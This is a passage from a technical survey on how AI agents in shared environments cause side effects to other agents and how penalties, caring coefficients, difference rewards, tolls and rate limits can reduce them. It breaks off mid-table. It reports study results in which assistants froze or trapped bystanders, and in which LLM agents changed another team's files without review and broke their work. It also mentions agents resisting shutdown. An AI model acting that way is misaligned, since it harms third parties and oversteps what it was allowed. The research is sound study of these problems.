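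A further difficulty is that other agents' behavior may depend on whether A acts. Suppose A and B share a pool of 100 API credits. A's task uses 40 of them, and A values whatever is left for its own later tasks. The table shows what a penalty on A's lost options would measure under each of three policies for B.

| B's policy | Credits left if A does nothing | Credits left if A does its task | A's measured effect | What B loses |
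|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 | Nothing |
| Use whatever A leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 credits |
| Use 30, and do A's task if A doesn't | 30 | 30 | 0 | Nothing |

In the first row, B's policy is fixed and A's effect is clear. In the other two, B responds to A's inaction. A's action is the same in all three rows, but its measured effect is 40 credits in one and zero in the others. The measure is also nearly the reverse of what B would want, because A receives the full penalty when B loses nothing and no penalty when B loses 40 credits.

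A could calculate what would happen if it did nothing if it knew B's policy. A perfect model of the API would not be enough, because the API doesn't determine how B reacts. B may still be learning, or it may respond differently depending on why it thinks A is idle. If B also has a side-effect penalty, the problem becomes circular because A has to predict what B would do if A were idle, while B's choice depends on a prediction about A. "Doing nothing" then has no single outcome that a designer could use as a baseline.

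The stepwise baseline reduces this problem, since B can react only a little to a one-step pause, but does not solve it. In the second row, B would need many steps to use up the credits that A left, so a one-step comparison would miss most of that response.

### Joint side effects

Even a more accurate baseline would not help when agents cause harm only in combination. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor that people also use. One robot with a large shelf leaves enough room for people to pass, but several at once block the corridor.

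Suppose the corridor is 3 meters wide, each loaded robot takes up 1.2 meters, and a person needs 0.8 meters to get past. One robot leaves 1.8 meters free, but two side by side leave only 0.6. An engineer who tests each robot alone finds that a person can always get past, and approves both. The blocked corridor is a joint side effect, a harm that several agents' actions cause together but none causes alone. The overload of the fare API when A and B both call it is another example.

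When two robots together block a corridor, testing each robot while the other is present detects the blockage but attributes all of it to each robot. This is because the corridor would be passable if either robot stayed away. If each robot receives the full penalty, both may take a long detour, although one detour would have been enough.

With more agents, the same measure can assign almost no blame to any of them. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations, the penalty rises with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot makes little difference in a corridor that ten are already blocking. If the penalty for n robots is ln(n + 1), removing one of eleven lowers it by only 3.5%.

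Depletion can produce a more extreme case. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 units of fish, and each plans to take 25. Any four of them would empty the lake, so each agent's baseline is an empty lake, and none of them is penalized for destroying the stock.

The three option-based methods would probably miss the blocked corridor even in a test with both robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the side effects do not stop the robots from completing their tasks, so the robots may lose no options even though the people who cannot get through lose one.

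### When help for one person costs another

Agents can also harm bystanders when they protect someone else's options instead of their own. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach goal squares, which move after every success. Boxes and walls stand in the way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

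The researchers measured how much control the user and the bystander had with a quantity called empowerment:

E = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. In the experiments, H was 3. An agent's empowerment is zero if it ends up on the same square whatever it does, and high if different actions reliably lead to different places. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

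The team trained assistants with two objectives. One was to maximize the user's empowerment, so that the user would have many options whatever their goal was. The other was to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment across 100 random layouts of a five-by-five grid.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
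|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes moved them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed it because doing so would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

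Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. If that is right, a detail of the assistant's internal model made a large difference to the bystander, which the designers never mentioned in the assistant's objective.

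The paper's rates count any drop in empowerment, however small. An assistant whose effects on the bystander were purely random would presumably cause a drop in about half of the layouts, so the rates near 50% are weak evidence of a systematic problem. The 96% rate is much harder to explain by chance, as is the gap between the two objectives in the last two rows. The random assistant is also an odd baseline, because in the last row it presumably sometimes freezes the bystander, which may account for part of the fall to 27%.

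Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation could both miss this kind of harm, though they did not test either method. Suppose an assistant controls all the doors in a building and opens them when it thinks the bystander should pass. Every room remains reachable, but the bystander's own actions no longer determine where it goes.

A further test used 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. This time, the assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The method also assumes that the assistant knows what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

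All of these users and bystanders followed fixed planning rules. A real bystander might learn to avoid the assistant or complain to its owner, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs outside the simulation.

### Which parts carry over

With many agents, relative reachability still works for lasting damage to a resource that the agent may need itself. If A alone ruins a shared lake, A loses its own future catch too, and the penalty counts that loss. The method fails for most congestion. A queue clears soon after A stops sending requests, so A loses almost no options and the penalty is small, however long the others had to wait. The method also fails in the hammer example.

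Attainable utility preservation needs several changes to protect other agents. Its formula works with any set of value functions, so a designer could replace A's own with estimates of what the other agents can achieve. The penalty should count only their losses, because a gain for B is not a harm. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to limit A's ability to resist shutdown, which a separate term could do instead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues take a similar approach, using "caring coefficients" to set how much each agent's results matter. The one-step baseline would also have to be replaced, or at least extended over more steps, to account for how long B has to wait.

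The future-task method's filter still works if the other agents follow fixed, predictable routines, such as scripts that run at set times. Its guarantee fails if they act at random, and its baseline becomes ambiguous if they respond to what A does. In all three cases, the list of tasks that A might receive later would also have to include the tasks that other agents are trying to complete now, with values based on those agents' abilities.

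None of these changes is enough for joint side effects, because a designer who examines one agent at a time may find nothing to penalize. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead use a central monitor that estimates the combined harm from all the robots' plans, then use blame assignment to divide the penalty among the robots.

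## Making an agent count the losses of other agents

An agent that keeps the only hammer loses none of its own options, so a penalty for losing them doesn't cover the harm to other agents. Several methods therefore include other agents' results in the objective. Some add the other agents' rewards to the agent's own. Others start with a result for the whole group, such as total waiting time or a blocked corridor, and calculate each agent's contribution to it.

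### Caring coefficients

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add a term to an agent's reward at the moment it finishes its task. Until then, the agent earns α₁ · r₁ per step, where r₁ is the ordinary task reward. On its last step it earns

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, and F(s′) measures how good that state is for the others. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task reward and to F(s′), respectively. If either coefficient is zero, the agent ignores that term.

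To calculate F, the agent needs a list of value functions V that the others might have and the probability P(V) of each. The researchers compared three versions in a small world where six agents want to play with the same doll, and the first decides where to leave it.

| Version | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Sum of P(V) · V(s′) | Close to most of the others |
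| Worst case | Lowest V(s′) on the list | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| No worse than before | Sum of P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it found the doll |

In the last row, s₀ is the starting state. This version gives no credit for improvements, and moving the doll would have put it farther from one of the agents.

Kitchen experiments show why it matters whose abilities the agent considers. One agent cooks, and another uses the kitchen afterwards. Each cell gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next.

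| Scenario | Task reward only | First agent's own future tasks | Next agent's value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, next agent fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, next agent fails | 1, next agent fails | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, next agent fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The middle column shows an adapted version of the future-task method, without its filter. This version works when the two agents are alike, as in the salad scenario, where the first agent only has to close the fridge. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy, so the first agent has to disinfect the kitchen, not just wipe it. In the salt scenario, a tall agent that plans for itself may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter one takes longer to get it. In the cookie scenario, the first agent preheats an oven it doesn't need. In all four, the considerate agent knew exactly what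 the next one wanted, which is rarely true outside an experiment.

For agents that act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace the final bonus with a share of the others' rewards at every step:

α₁ · r₁ + sum over other agents i of αᵢ · (expected reward of agent i)

They used this formula in the world with one factory key, where keeping the key saved the first agent one point but made the second lose 90. With α₁ set to 1, the first agent returns the key when the other coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule: an animal should help another if the benefit to the other, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's own loss. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the same rule to two agents that have to swap places and would normally block each other.

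Increasing the coefficient does not always improve the outcome. When it exceeds 1, the first agent waits while the second uses the key. The first then scores −33 and the second −25, instead of the reverse, and the total stays at −58. In another version, where the agents enter one after the other, a high coefficient made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory for its successor, and it lost more points than the successor gained. Caring about one agent can also harm another. In a third environment, the agent could have a separate coefficient for each of the others. With a coefficient of 10 for the owner of a garden, it gave up 50 points to build a fence that protected the flowers but forced a third agent to take a longer route.

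All of these experiments assume that the other agents follow fixed policies. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose this assumption because an agent often cannot make people cooperate and has to take their behavior as given. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to symbolic planning and defines side effects by their effect on other agents' ability to act. But experiments with fixed policies don't show what happens when every agent is considerate. Two agents with coefficients above 1 would each prefer the other to take the key first, and might both wait.

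### Imagining the other agent's position

Someone has to supply the list of value functions. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, avoid this by having the agent use its own rewards as a guide to everyone else's. Their method, Empathic DQN, constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and its neighbor have swapped places. It then scores each action by

β · (agent's own value) + (1 − β) · (value to the agent after the swap)

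The weight β is the agent's selfishness. At 1, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random, and either could injure the other in a collision. The robot earned a point for each step it stayed in operation. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. The cat was the only danger in the room and left if injured, so selfish robots made the room safer for themselves by injuring it. In a second test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less than the one before. The batteries were shared most equally at a selfishness of 0.5, while at 0.25 the robot took fewer than the human.

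The method fails when the agents have different goals. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. The problem is less obvious with the airline's API. Agent A earns a point per answered call, so it would assume that B does too. If A floods the API, A gets about 69 answers and B gets 31, and B's booking fails. If A slows to 60 calls, A gets 60 answers and B gets 40, and the booking succeeds. The total is 100 either way, so A would have no reason to slow down even if it weighed B's points equally with its own.

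The swap also required information a real robot would lack, since the program had access to the cat's location even when the robot could not see it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which proposes a successor, reports that Empathic DQN did not effectively avoid side effects in its own test worlds.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer approached the problem from the side of the group. Their work on "collective intelligence", which began in the 1990s, looks for rewards that lead separate learning programs to improve a result G for the whole system, even though each program pursues only its own reward. One answer is the difference reward:

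Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) loosely describes the second term of this reward as the result if the agent "had never existed". One form of the reward is therefore called "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*.

The second term does not depend on agent i's actions. If i changes its action and Dᵢ rises by 5, the whole rise comes from the first term, so G has also risen by 5. An agent can therefore never increase its difference reward by making the group worse off.

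For the earlier commuter who could work from home, the trip is worth 70 minutes but uses 98.4 minutes of everyone's combined time. The difference reward for making the trip is 70 − 98.4, or −28.4, so a commuter who maximizes this reward stays at home. The subtraction makes the commuter account for the marginal external cost, as an ideal toll would.

Giving every agent the group result G as its reward would also align them with the group, but G depends on everyone, so an agent can hardly tell how its own action affected it. In *Providing Effective Access to Shared Resources*, Airiau, Sen and colleagues compare using G to paying every citizen according to national GDP. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, subtracting from G the result the group would get without the agent removes much of the noise that other agents add.

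Airiau and colleagues tested the idea on shared printers. Ten users each had eight types of print job, and 80 agents, one per user and type, each chose one of six printers. Each agent's only information about the system was its reward after each round. In one test, the goal was to minimize the most dissatisfied user's delays. Agents that received a difference reward did best. Selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own user's results, made the outcome worse as they learned, because each became better at interfering with the others. Difference rewards also gave more consistent results, with standard deviations of about 1 and 2 for the two types of difference reward tested, compared with 14 for selfish agents and 24 for agents rewarded with G.

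In other tests, agents rewarded with G improved faster at first, but this advantage disappeared once each group used its best learning schedule. The benefit of difference rewards grew as the number of users rose from 5 to 25, as expected if noise is the problem.

Alignment does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose five agents are about to empty a lake, and any four of them could empty it. No agent can improve the result by holding back alone, so a difference reward gives none of them a reason to hold back. Somebody also has to define G and calculate what it would have been without each agent. A company that runs 80 print agents can do that, but the travel agency and B's company have no common G.

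### Dividing the penalty for a joint side effect

Rustagi and Saisubramanian developed a related method, RECON, for robots that do harm only in combination, such as those that block a corridor together. It has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores the others.
2. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty for all the plans together. The monitor must already have a model of which combinations are harmful, either from its designers or from human feedback.
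3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the system divides it among the robots. For each robot, it calculates how low the penalty could have been if only that robot had done something else, such as carrying a smaller shelf.
4. The robots plan again, each with its own share of the penalty. The task still ranks first, so the penalty only decides between plans that are good enough for the task.

Let R be the joint penalty, R* the largest joint penalty possible, and Rᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved on its own. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the raw blame and the final share are

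bᵢ = ½ · (R* + R − Rᵢ)

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / (sum of all robots' raw blame)

Suppose two robots carrying large shelves block a corridor, and the penalty is 10, the largest possible. Robot 1 could have cut the penalty to 0 by carrying a small shelf. Robot 2 had no other shelf to carry, so it could not have changed the penalty.

- Robot 1's raw blame is ½ · (10 + 10 − 0) = 10.
- Robot 2's raw blame is ½ · (10 + 10 − 10) = 5.

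The shares are 10/15 and 5/15 of the penalty, or about 6.7 and 3.3. Robot 2 bears a third of the penalty for something it could not have prevented.

### Whether the division is fair

Robot 2's share comes from the R* in the formula, which gives every robot some raw blame whatever it did. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include it to keep the shares from becoming negative or exceeding the joint penalty. As they say, robots already doing their best receive less blame than others, but the difference can be small.

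| Case (largest possible penalty 10) | Robot that could have prevented the harm | Each robot that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, penalty 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Two robots, penalty 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Ten robots, penalty 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the nine robots that could do nothing carry 82% of the penalty between them.

These shares of blame would be unfair as punishment, but they serve only to change the robots' plans. The flaw is less serious here because the robots put their tasks ahead of the penalty. A robot with no alternative keeps its plan, and undeserved blame cannot make it sacrifice its task. The robot that could help needs only a small penalty to prefer a harmless plan that is just as good for its task. Diluting the blame would matter much more if the robots weighed the penalty against the task. If a detour lowered a robot's task score by 3 points and prevented 10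 points of harm, a robot that received only 1.8 points of blame would not take it.

The standard alternative is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the penalty when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In the corridor, whichever robot joins second raises the penalty from 0 to 10, so each robot's share is 5.

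That calculation compares each robot's presence with its absence. It could instead compare the robot's original plan with its best alternative, so that a robot "joins" by sticking to its original plan. Robot 2 then adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while robot 1 gets 10. RECON's 6.7 and 3.3 fall between the two answers. Much of the disagreement about fairness is therefore about whether a robot should be held responsible for being present or only for what it could have done differently.

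*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that Shapley-based shares reflect each agent's contribution and never fall when an agent's influence grows. RECON's shares also rise with a robot's power to prevent the harm. However, RECON assigns a share to an agent that makes no difference, while the Shapley value assigns it none. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object to the Shapley value mainly because of the computation it requires. An exact calculation has to consider every possible subgroup, about 34 million for 25 robots and 10³⁰ for 100, whereas RECON considers one robot at a time.

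For teams of language-model agents, the hard part may be working out which agent did what. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues that Shapley shares give little guidance when a team fails completely and there is no reward to divide. Its method instead looks for the first harmful message and still credits later attempts at repair. This would not help when messages that are harmless individually cause a side effect together. One test case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) included a penalty for not clearly opposing an unproven treatment. Any one of three agents would have triggered the penalty alone, but the automated analysis blamed only one of them.

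### Robots that replan together

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated robots working underwater near coral, in a kitchen and in a warehouse. RECON reduced the joint penalty more than the other methods did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes in the underwater simulation and 12 minutes in the warehouse, but almost three and a half hours in the kitchen.

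They also tested two real wheeled robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots were in a harmful state. The RECON version tested here uses machine learning to extend the penalties to situations that did not occur in the original plans.

| Method | Time in harmful states |
|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid side effects | 40% |
| Difference reward | 39% |
| Caring coefficients | 47% |
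| RECON, extended version | 10% |

RECON's advantage is large, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the other two methods because Rustagi and Saisubramanian had to adapt both. According to the published formula, their version of the difference reward compares the actual penalty with the penalty for the robot's worst alternative, rather than the penalty in the robot's absence. A robot that could have avoided all harm might therefore get no blame if it also had an equally harmful option. The caring coefficients came from a method for one considerate agent among others with fixed policies, but here both robots were changing their plans.

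In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work in which only one agent accounts for the harm. In their method, neighboring robots choose their actions together and learn a shared estimate of the harm, so it doesn't have to be divided among them. Each robot also has a slack, which limits how much task performance it may give up.

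Rustagi and Saisubramanian mainly tested their method on robots that pushed boxes and made too much noise if neighbors pushed at the same time. With six robots, the method removed about 60% of the side effects, compared with about 50% when the robots split each penalty equally and did not coordinate. The best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots, but those robots used 36% of their slack on average, while smaller groups used 3% to 7%. The method assumes that human feedback about harm has no errors and that the harm appears immediately. They add that this kind of coordination becomes impractical in large groups.

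### Losses that others hide or exaggerate

An agent can count the losses of others only if it knows about them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning what others value by watching them, running simulations or asking many people. They acknowledge that mistakes could lead an agent to harm the people it is trying to help.

Asking the other agents about their rewards also gives their principals a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A gives B's reward the same weight as its own. If B reports that a successful minute is worth 1 point, A compares 69 points for flooding with 60 + 1 for slowing down, and it floods. If B reports 10 points, slowing down totals 70, so A slows down. The reward formula gives B no incentive to report honestly. The worst-case version is especially easy to manipulate, because A gives full weight to even a single extreme value function if it thinks that function has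 any chance of being true.

An agent can partly solve this by counting what others can still do instead of how much they want to do it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a building where an agent had to leave the mailroom key in one of three places. It only needed to know which rooms five other agents could enter. With a coefficient of 1, it chose a nearby room open to two of them. With a coefficient of 5, it walked to a room open to four, and with 25, it walked to a common area open to all five. An agent on the fare API could count rejected calls in the same way. A count of rejected calls is harder to fake than a claim about value, although B could still send calls it doesn't need.

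An agent may consider some agents' losses and overlook others'. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave language-model agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. When the official reviewer was unavailable, agents often changed files for each other as a favor, and some of these favors broke the work of an absent team. The agents' rewards did not account for the absent team, and by default the agents did not know about the harm. In a synthetic codebase, agents did such favors in 58.8% of runs. On tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of the completed favors harmed the absent team, even though there was always a safe way to make the change.

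### Weighing one agent's loss against another's

Caring coefficients are used to weight and add rewards that may not share a common scale. A earns a point per answered poll and B a point per successful minute, so A slows down only if its coefficient for B exceeds about 9.2. If B's designer had chosen 100 points per minute instead of one, the threshold would be about 0.092. Neither threshold measures how much the group booking matters to people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and doubt that designers can always solve it by adjusting the coefficients.

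A rough coefficient is often good enough. In the world with the factory key, any coefficient between 0.011 and 1 produces the same behavior, so the designer could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still get the key returned. Many of the side effects that most need preventing probably also involve a tiny saving for one agent and a large loss for another. The exact coefficient matters more when the saving and the loss are closer in size.

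A designer may also care about how losses are distributed. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest giving larger coefficients to agents that are worse off, or letting the members of a group vote on what the agent should value. Voting avoids comparing the size of people's rewards, but it ignores how strongly each person feels.

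Language-model agents may already give some weight to other agents' payoffs without any formula for doing so. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models their behavior as a mixture of their own payoff, their estimates of the others' payoffs and a tendency to act alike. In this model, agents in identical positions move toward maximizing the total payoff, but agents in very different positions do not reach the highest total. This is discouraging for side effects because the agent that causes harm and the one that suffers it are often in very different positions.

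### Considerate agents among selfish ones

The earlier game with two agents and an API shows what consideration can cost. Let A add w times B's delay to its own.

| | A's cost if it paces | A's cost if it floods |
|---|---|---|
| **B paces** | 1 + w | 4w |
| **B floods** | 4 | 3 + 3w |

If w is above 1/3, pacing is better for A in both rows. Two agents like this wait one minute each instead of three. But if B is selfish, it floods and waits zero minutes, while A waits four. The total delay is still lower than if both had flooded, four minutes instead of six, but A's principal might switch to a more selfish agent. When Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied whoever did best, selfish instructions spread to 81% of users in large groups.

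A could make its concern for B conditional, pacing its requests only as long as B does the same. This works if the agents meet repeatedly and can recognize each other, but users of a public API usually can't recognize each other. *Be Considerate* doesn't cover this strategy, because it treats the other agents' policies as fixed, so those agents cannot respond to a threat.

Another option is to make the agent less vulnerable to others. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as the reward it could destroy by acting against the other for one step. They subtract λ times this power from the vulnerable agent's reward, where λ sets how much safety matters, and prove that the resulting game always has an equilibrium. They tested this in a cooking game with a shared pot nearby and private pots farther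 away. A partner could ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. With the penalty, the agents earned about 10% less reward, and their partners' power over them fell by about 60%.

This helps only if the agent has an option that leaves it less exposed to the other agent. In the API game, B can add three minutes to A's delay by flooding, whether A paces or floods, so the penalty gives A no reason to prefer either, though it might lead A to pay for a second source of fare data. Li and Dennis tested only teams with a common reward, and their measure covers a single hostile step, not a competitor that takes a little more every day.

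### Harm that the task requires

RECON ranks the task above avoiding side effects, so it permits any harm that the best plan for the task involves. If A's task is to get as many answers as possible, flooding the API is its best plan, and no penalty for harming B can change that. In their simulations, Rustagi and Saisubramanian found that some side effects remained even when every robot replanned. They call this "a problem characteristic and not a limitation of RECON", because the robots could not both avoid the harm and complete their tasks optimally. This is a fair description of the algorithm, although ranking the task first was a design choice.

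Slack makes the ranking less strict. A would have to give up about 13% of its answers to let B's booking through, so 15% slack would be enough and 10% would not. But the limit does not depend on the size of the harm, so with 10% slack A would refuse to give up the 13% even if B were booking a medical flight.

Caring coefficients take the size of the harm into account, since a large enough loss to others outweighs the gain on the task. But the designer has to choose the coefficients, and a large enough gain can still justify harming another agent. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) sets penalties high enough to make harmful behavior unprofitable and scales them by each agent's responsibility. This requires knowing roughly how much an agent could gain by causing harm. Ranking the avoidance of harm above the task would protect others most reliably, but an agent on a busy API could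 then make hardly any calls, because almost every call delays another agent.

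## Prices, limits and coordinators at the shared resource

The airline could also leave agent A's objective alone and charge for calls. Suppose, as in the bargaining example, that the booking is worth $5 a minute to B's company, and that polling 90 times a minute instead of 60 is worth an extra $2 a minute to the travel agency. At 10 cents a call, the 30 extra polls cost $3, so the agency is better off without them. B pays $4 for its 40 calls and completes a booking worth $5. This works even if neither agent is designed to consider the other or has any information about it.

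A price influences only an agent that takes money into account. If A earns a point for every answered poll and its objective doesn't include the bill, it will keep polling at full speed until the agency changes its instructions or the budget runs out.

### Tolls and difference rewards

Economists usually recommend a toll equal to the marginal external cost. On Pigou's two roads, everyone takes the narrow road although an even split would be best. At that split, each driver on the narrow road adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' trips, so the toll should be worth 30 minutes of a driver's time.

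If x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the drive there takes 60x minutes, and the toll adds the equivalent of 30 minutes. The total equals the 60 minutes on the wide road when x is one half, so drivers split evenly between the two roads. The average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45, the lowest possible.

Drivers on the narrow road spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30, so every driver still loses the equivalent of an hour. The whole saving goes to whoever collects the toll, and drivers are better off only if they get the money back in some form, such as an equal payment to each.

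The toll gives a driver the same incentive as a difference reward. A driver's own cost plus the toll equals the amount by which that driver raises the total cost, and a difference reward penalizes the driver by the same amount if the group's result is defined as the negative of the total cost. On the narrow road at the best split, this amount is 30 + 30 = 60 minutes. But a difference reward has to be part of each agent's objective, while a toll also works on agents whose designers don't know about the problem.

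### What the operator must know

*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out that an operator needs to know the demand to set the toll in advance. If the operator of Pigou's roads expects only a quarter of the actual traffic, the standard formula gives a toll of 15 minutes. Three quarters of the drivers then take the narrow road, and the average trip lasts 48.75 minutes. This still achieves three quarters of the possible saving, so a rough toll can be much better than none. On these two roads, however, the operator could charge 30 minutes regardless of demand. In light traffic, everyone would still take the narrow road, which is best in that case.

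The operator also has to convert minutes into money, but a minute may be worth a cent to one principal and several dollars to another. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) proves that market-clearing tolls minimize the total cost when each user's time is weighted by its value to that user. An operator can look for such a price by trial and error, raising it when too many users arrive and lowering it when capacity stays idle. The method in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) adjusts tolls over time, but assumes that they change more slowly than travelers change routes. Software agents can react within seconds, which helps satisfy that assumption. If the price changed just as quickly, the price and the agents might keep overshooting in response to each other.

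A single price is also inadequate when some users cause much more congestion than others. *Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks* (2020) gives an example with two types of vehicle in which a uniform toll can leave the total cost arbitrarily many times higher than the optimum. In another example, even marginal cost tolls allowed an equilibrium with a cost of 23.6, when the lowest possible cost was 23. An API that charges the same for looking up one fare as for analyzing a thousand pages has a similar problem.

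### Why tolls do not balance two equal roads

Language-model commuters jammed one of two identical roads because they predicted each other badly, and a toll does little to fix that. With 25 commuters on each road, an additional commuter on either would add a total of 38.4 minutes to the others' travel times, so tolls based on that delay would be equal. Equal tolls don't change the equilibrium, because only the difference between the two tolls affects it.

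The operator could base the tolls on actual traffic instead. When 47 commuters use one road and three use the other, a commuter who switches to the emptier road saves 68.8 minutes, and tolls set at the marginal external cost would double that gain to 137.6. But the GPT agents had already passed up the 68.8-minute saving, apparently because they expected a rush to the emptier road. A bigger reward might even strengthen this expectation.

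Issuing twenty-five permits for each road would solve the problem without requiring any agent to predict what the others will do. Each agent asks for a road and gets a permit if one is left, or takes the other road if not.

### Rate limits and back-off

A permit is a kind of limit. On an API, a rate limit caps how many calls a user can make per minute, while a quota caps the total over a longer period. Quotas are better suited to a stock, such as a shared pool of credits. If the airline allows each customer 50 calls a minute, B gets its 40 answers and A gets 50, but ten calls go unused. Max-min fairness avoids this waste by letting a user exceed an equal share as long as nobody else gets less. A then gets 60 answers and B still gets 40.

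When a limit causes rejections, the agents' reactions can make the overload worse. This happened on the early internet in October 1986, when the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40 (Jacobson, 1988, *Congestion Avoidance and Control*). When the network was busy, computers mistook late packets (small units of data) for lost ones and sent them again. The duplicates used up capacity when it was already scarce.

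Jacobson and Mike Karels changed how computers send data in several ways:

- A sender starts with one packet in transit and adds another each time the receiver confirms a packet.
- The sender tracks how much delays vary, so it rarely mistakes a late packet for a lost one.
- If it has to resend the same packet repeatedly, it waits exponentially longer each time.
- After a loss, it starts again from one packet, quickly returns to half of its previous level, and then adds only about one packet per round trip.

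The increases are small and the cuts are large because networks overload easily and recover slowly. Jacobson tested the effect with four simultaneous transfers over a link with a capacity of 25 kilobytes per second.

| | Without congestion avoidance | With congestion avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Resent packets | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
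| Capacity wasted (kilobytes per second) | About 6 | None |

AI agents can follow similar rules when an API rejects their calls. Copies of the same agent should also each wait a random time before retrying, because if they all fail together and wait exactly two seconds, they will collide again.

Back-off is voluntary, however, so an agent that ignores it can take the capacity that other agents give up. Jacobson noted that senders can keep total traffic within the network's capacity, but only the gateways where their traffic meets have enough information to divide it fairly. He expected future gateways to drop most of the packets from any computer that took more than its share. An API's server is in the same position because it receives every customer's calls.

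### The harm threshold

The operator still has to decide how much a new agent may disturb existing users. Network engineers face this question whenever someone invents a new congestion control algorithm, the rule that determines how fast a computer sends data. They have often tested whether the new algorithm shares a link equally with existing traffic. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, object that existing algorithms don't share links equally even with each other. Jain's index, a common measure of equality, also gives the same score whether the new algorithm takes 90% of the link or leaves 90% to others.

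They propose measuring harm instead. If existing traffic achieves x alone and y once the newcomer is present, then

harm = (x − y) / x

when more is better, as with speed, and (y − x) / y when less is better, as with delay. Suppose Alice's video call runs at 15 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Her roommate starts a large download, and the call drops to 10 megabits with a delay of 50 milliseconds. The download has done a harm of 0.33 to her speed and 0.2 to her delay.

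Ware and colleagues propose that a newcomer may harm existing traffic no more than that traffic already harms itself. They consider three ways to make this threshold precise.

| Version | Harm the newcomer may do | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
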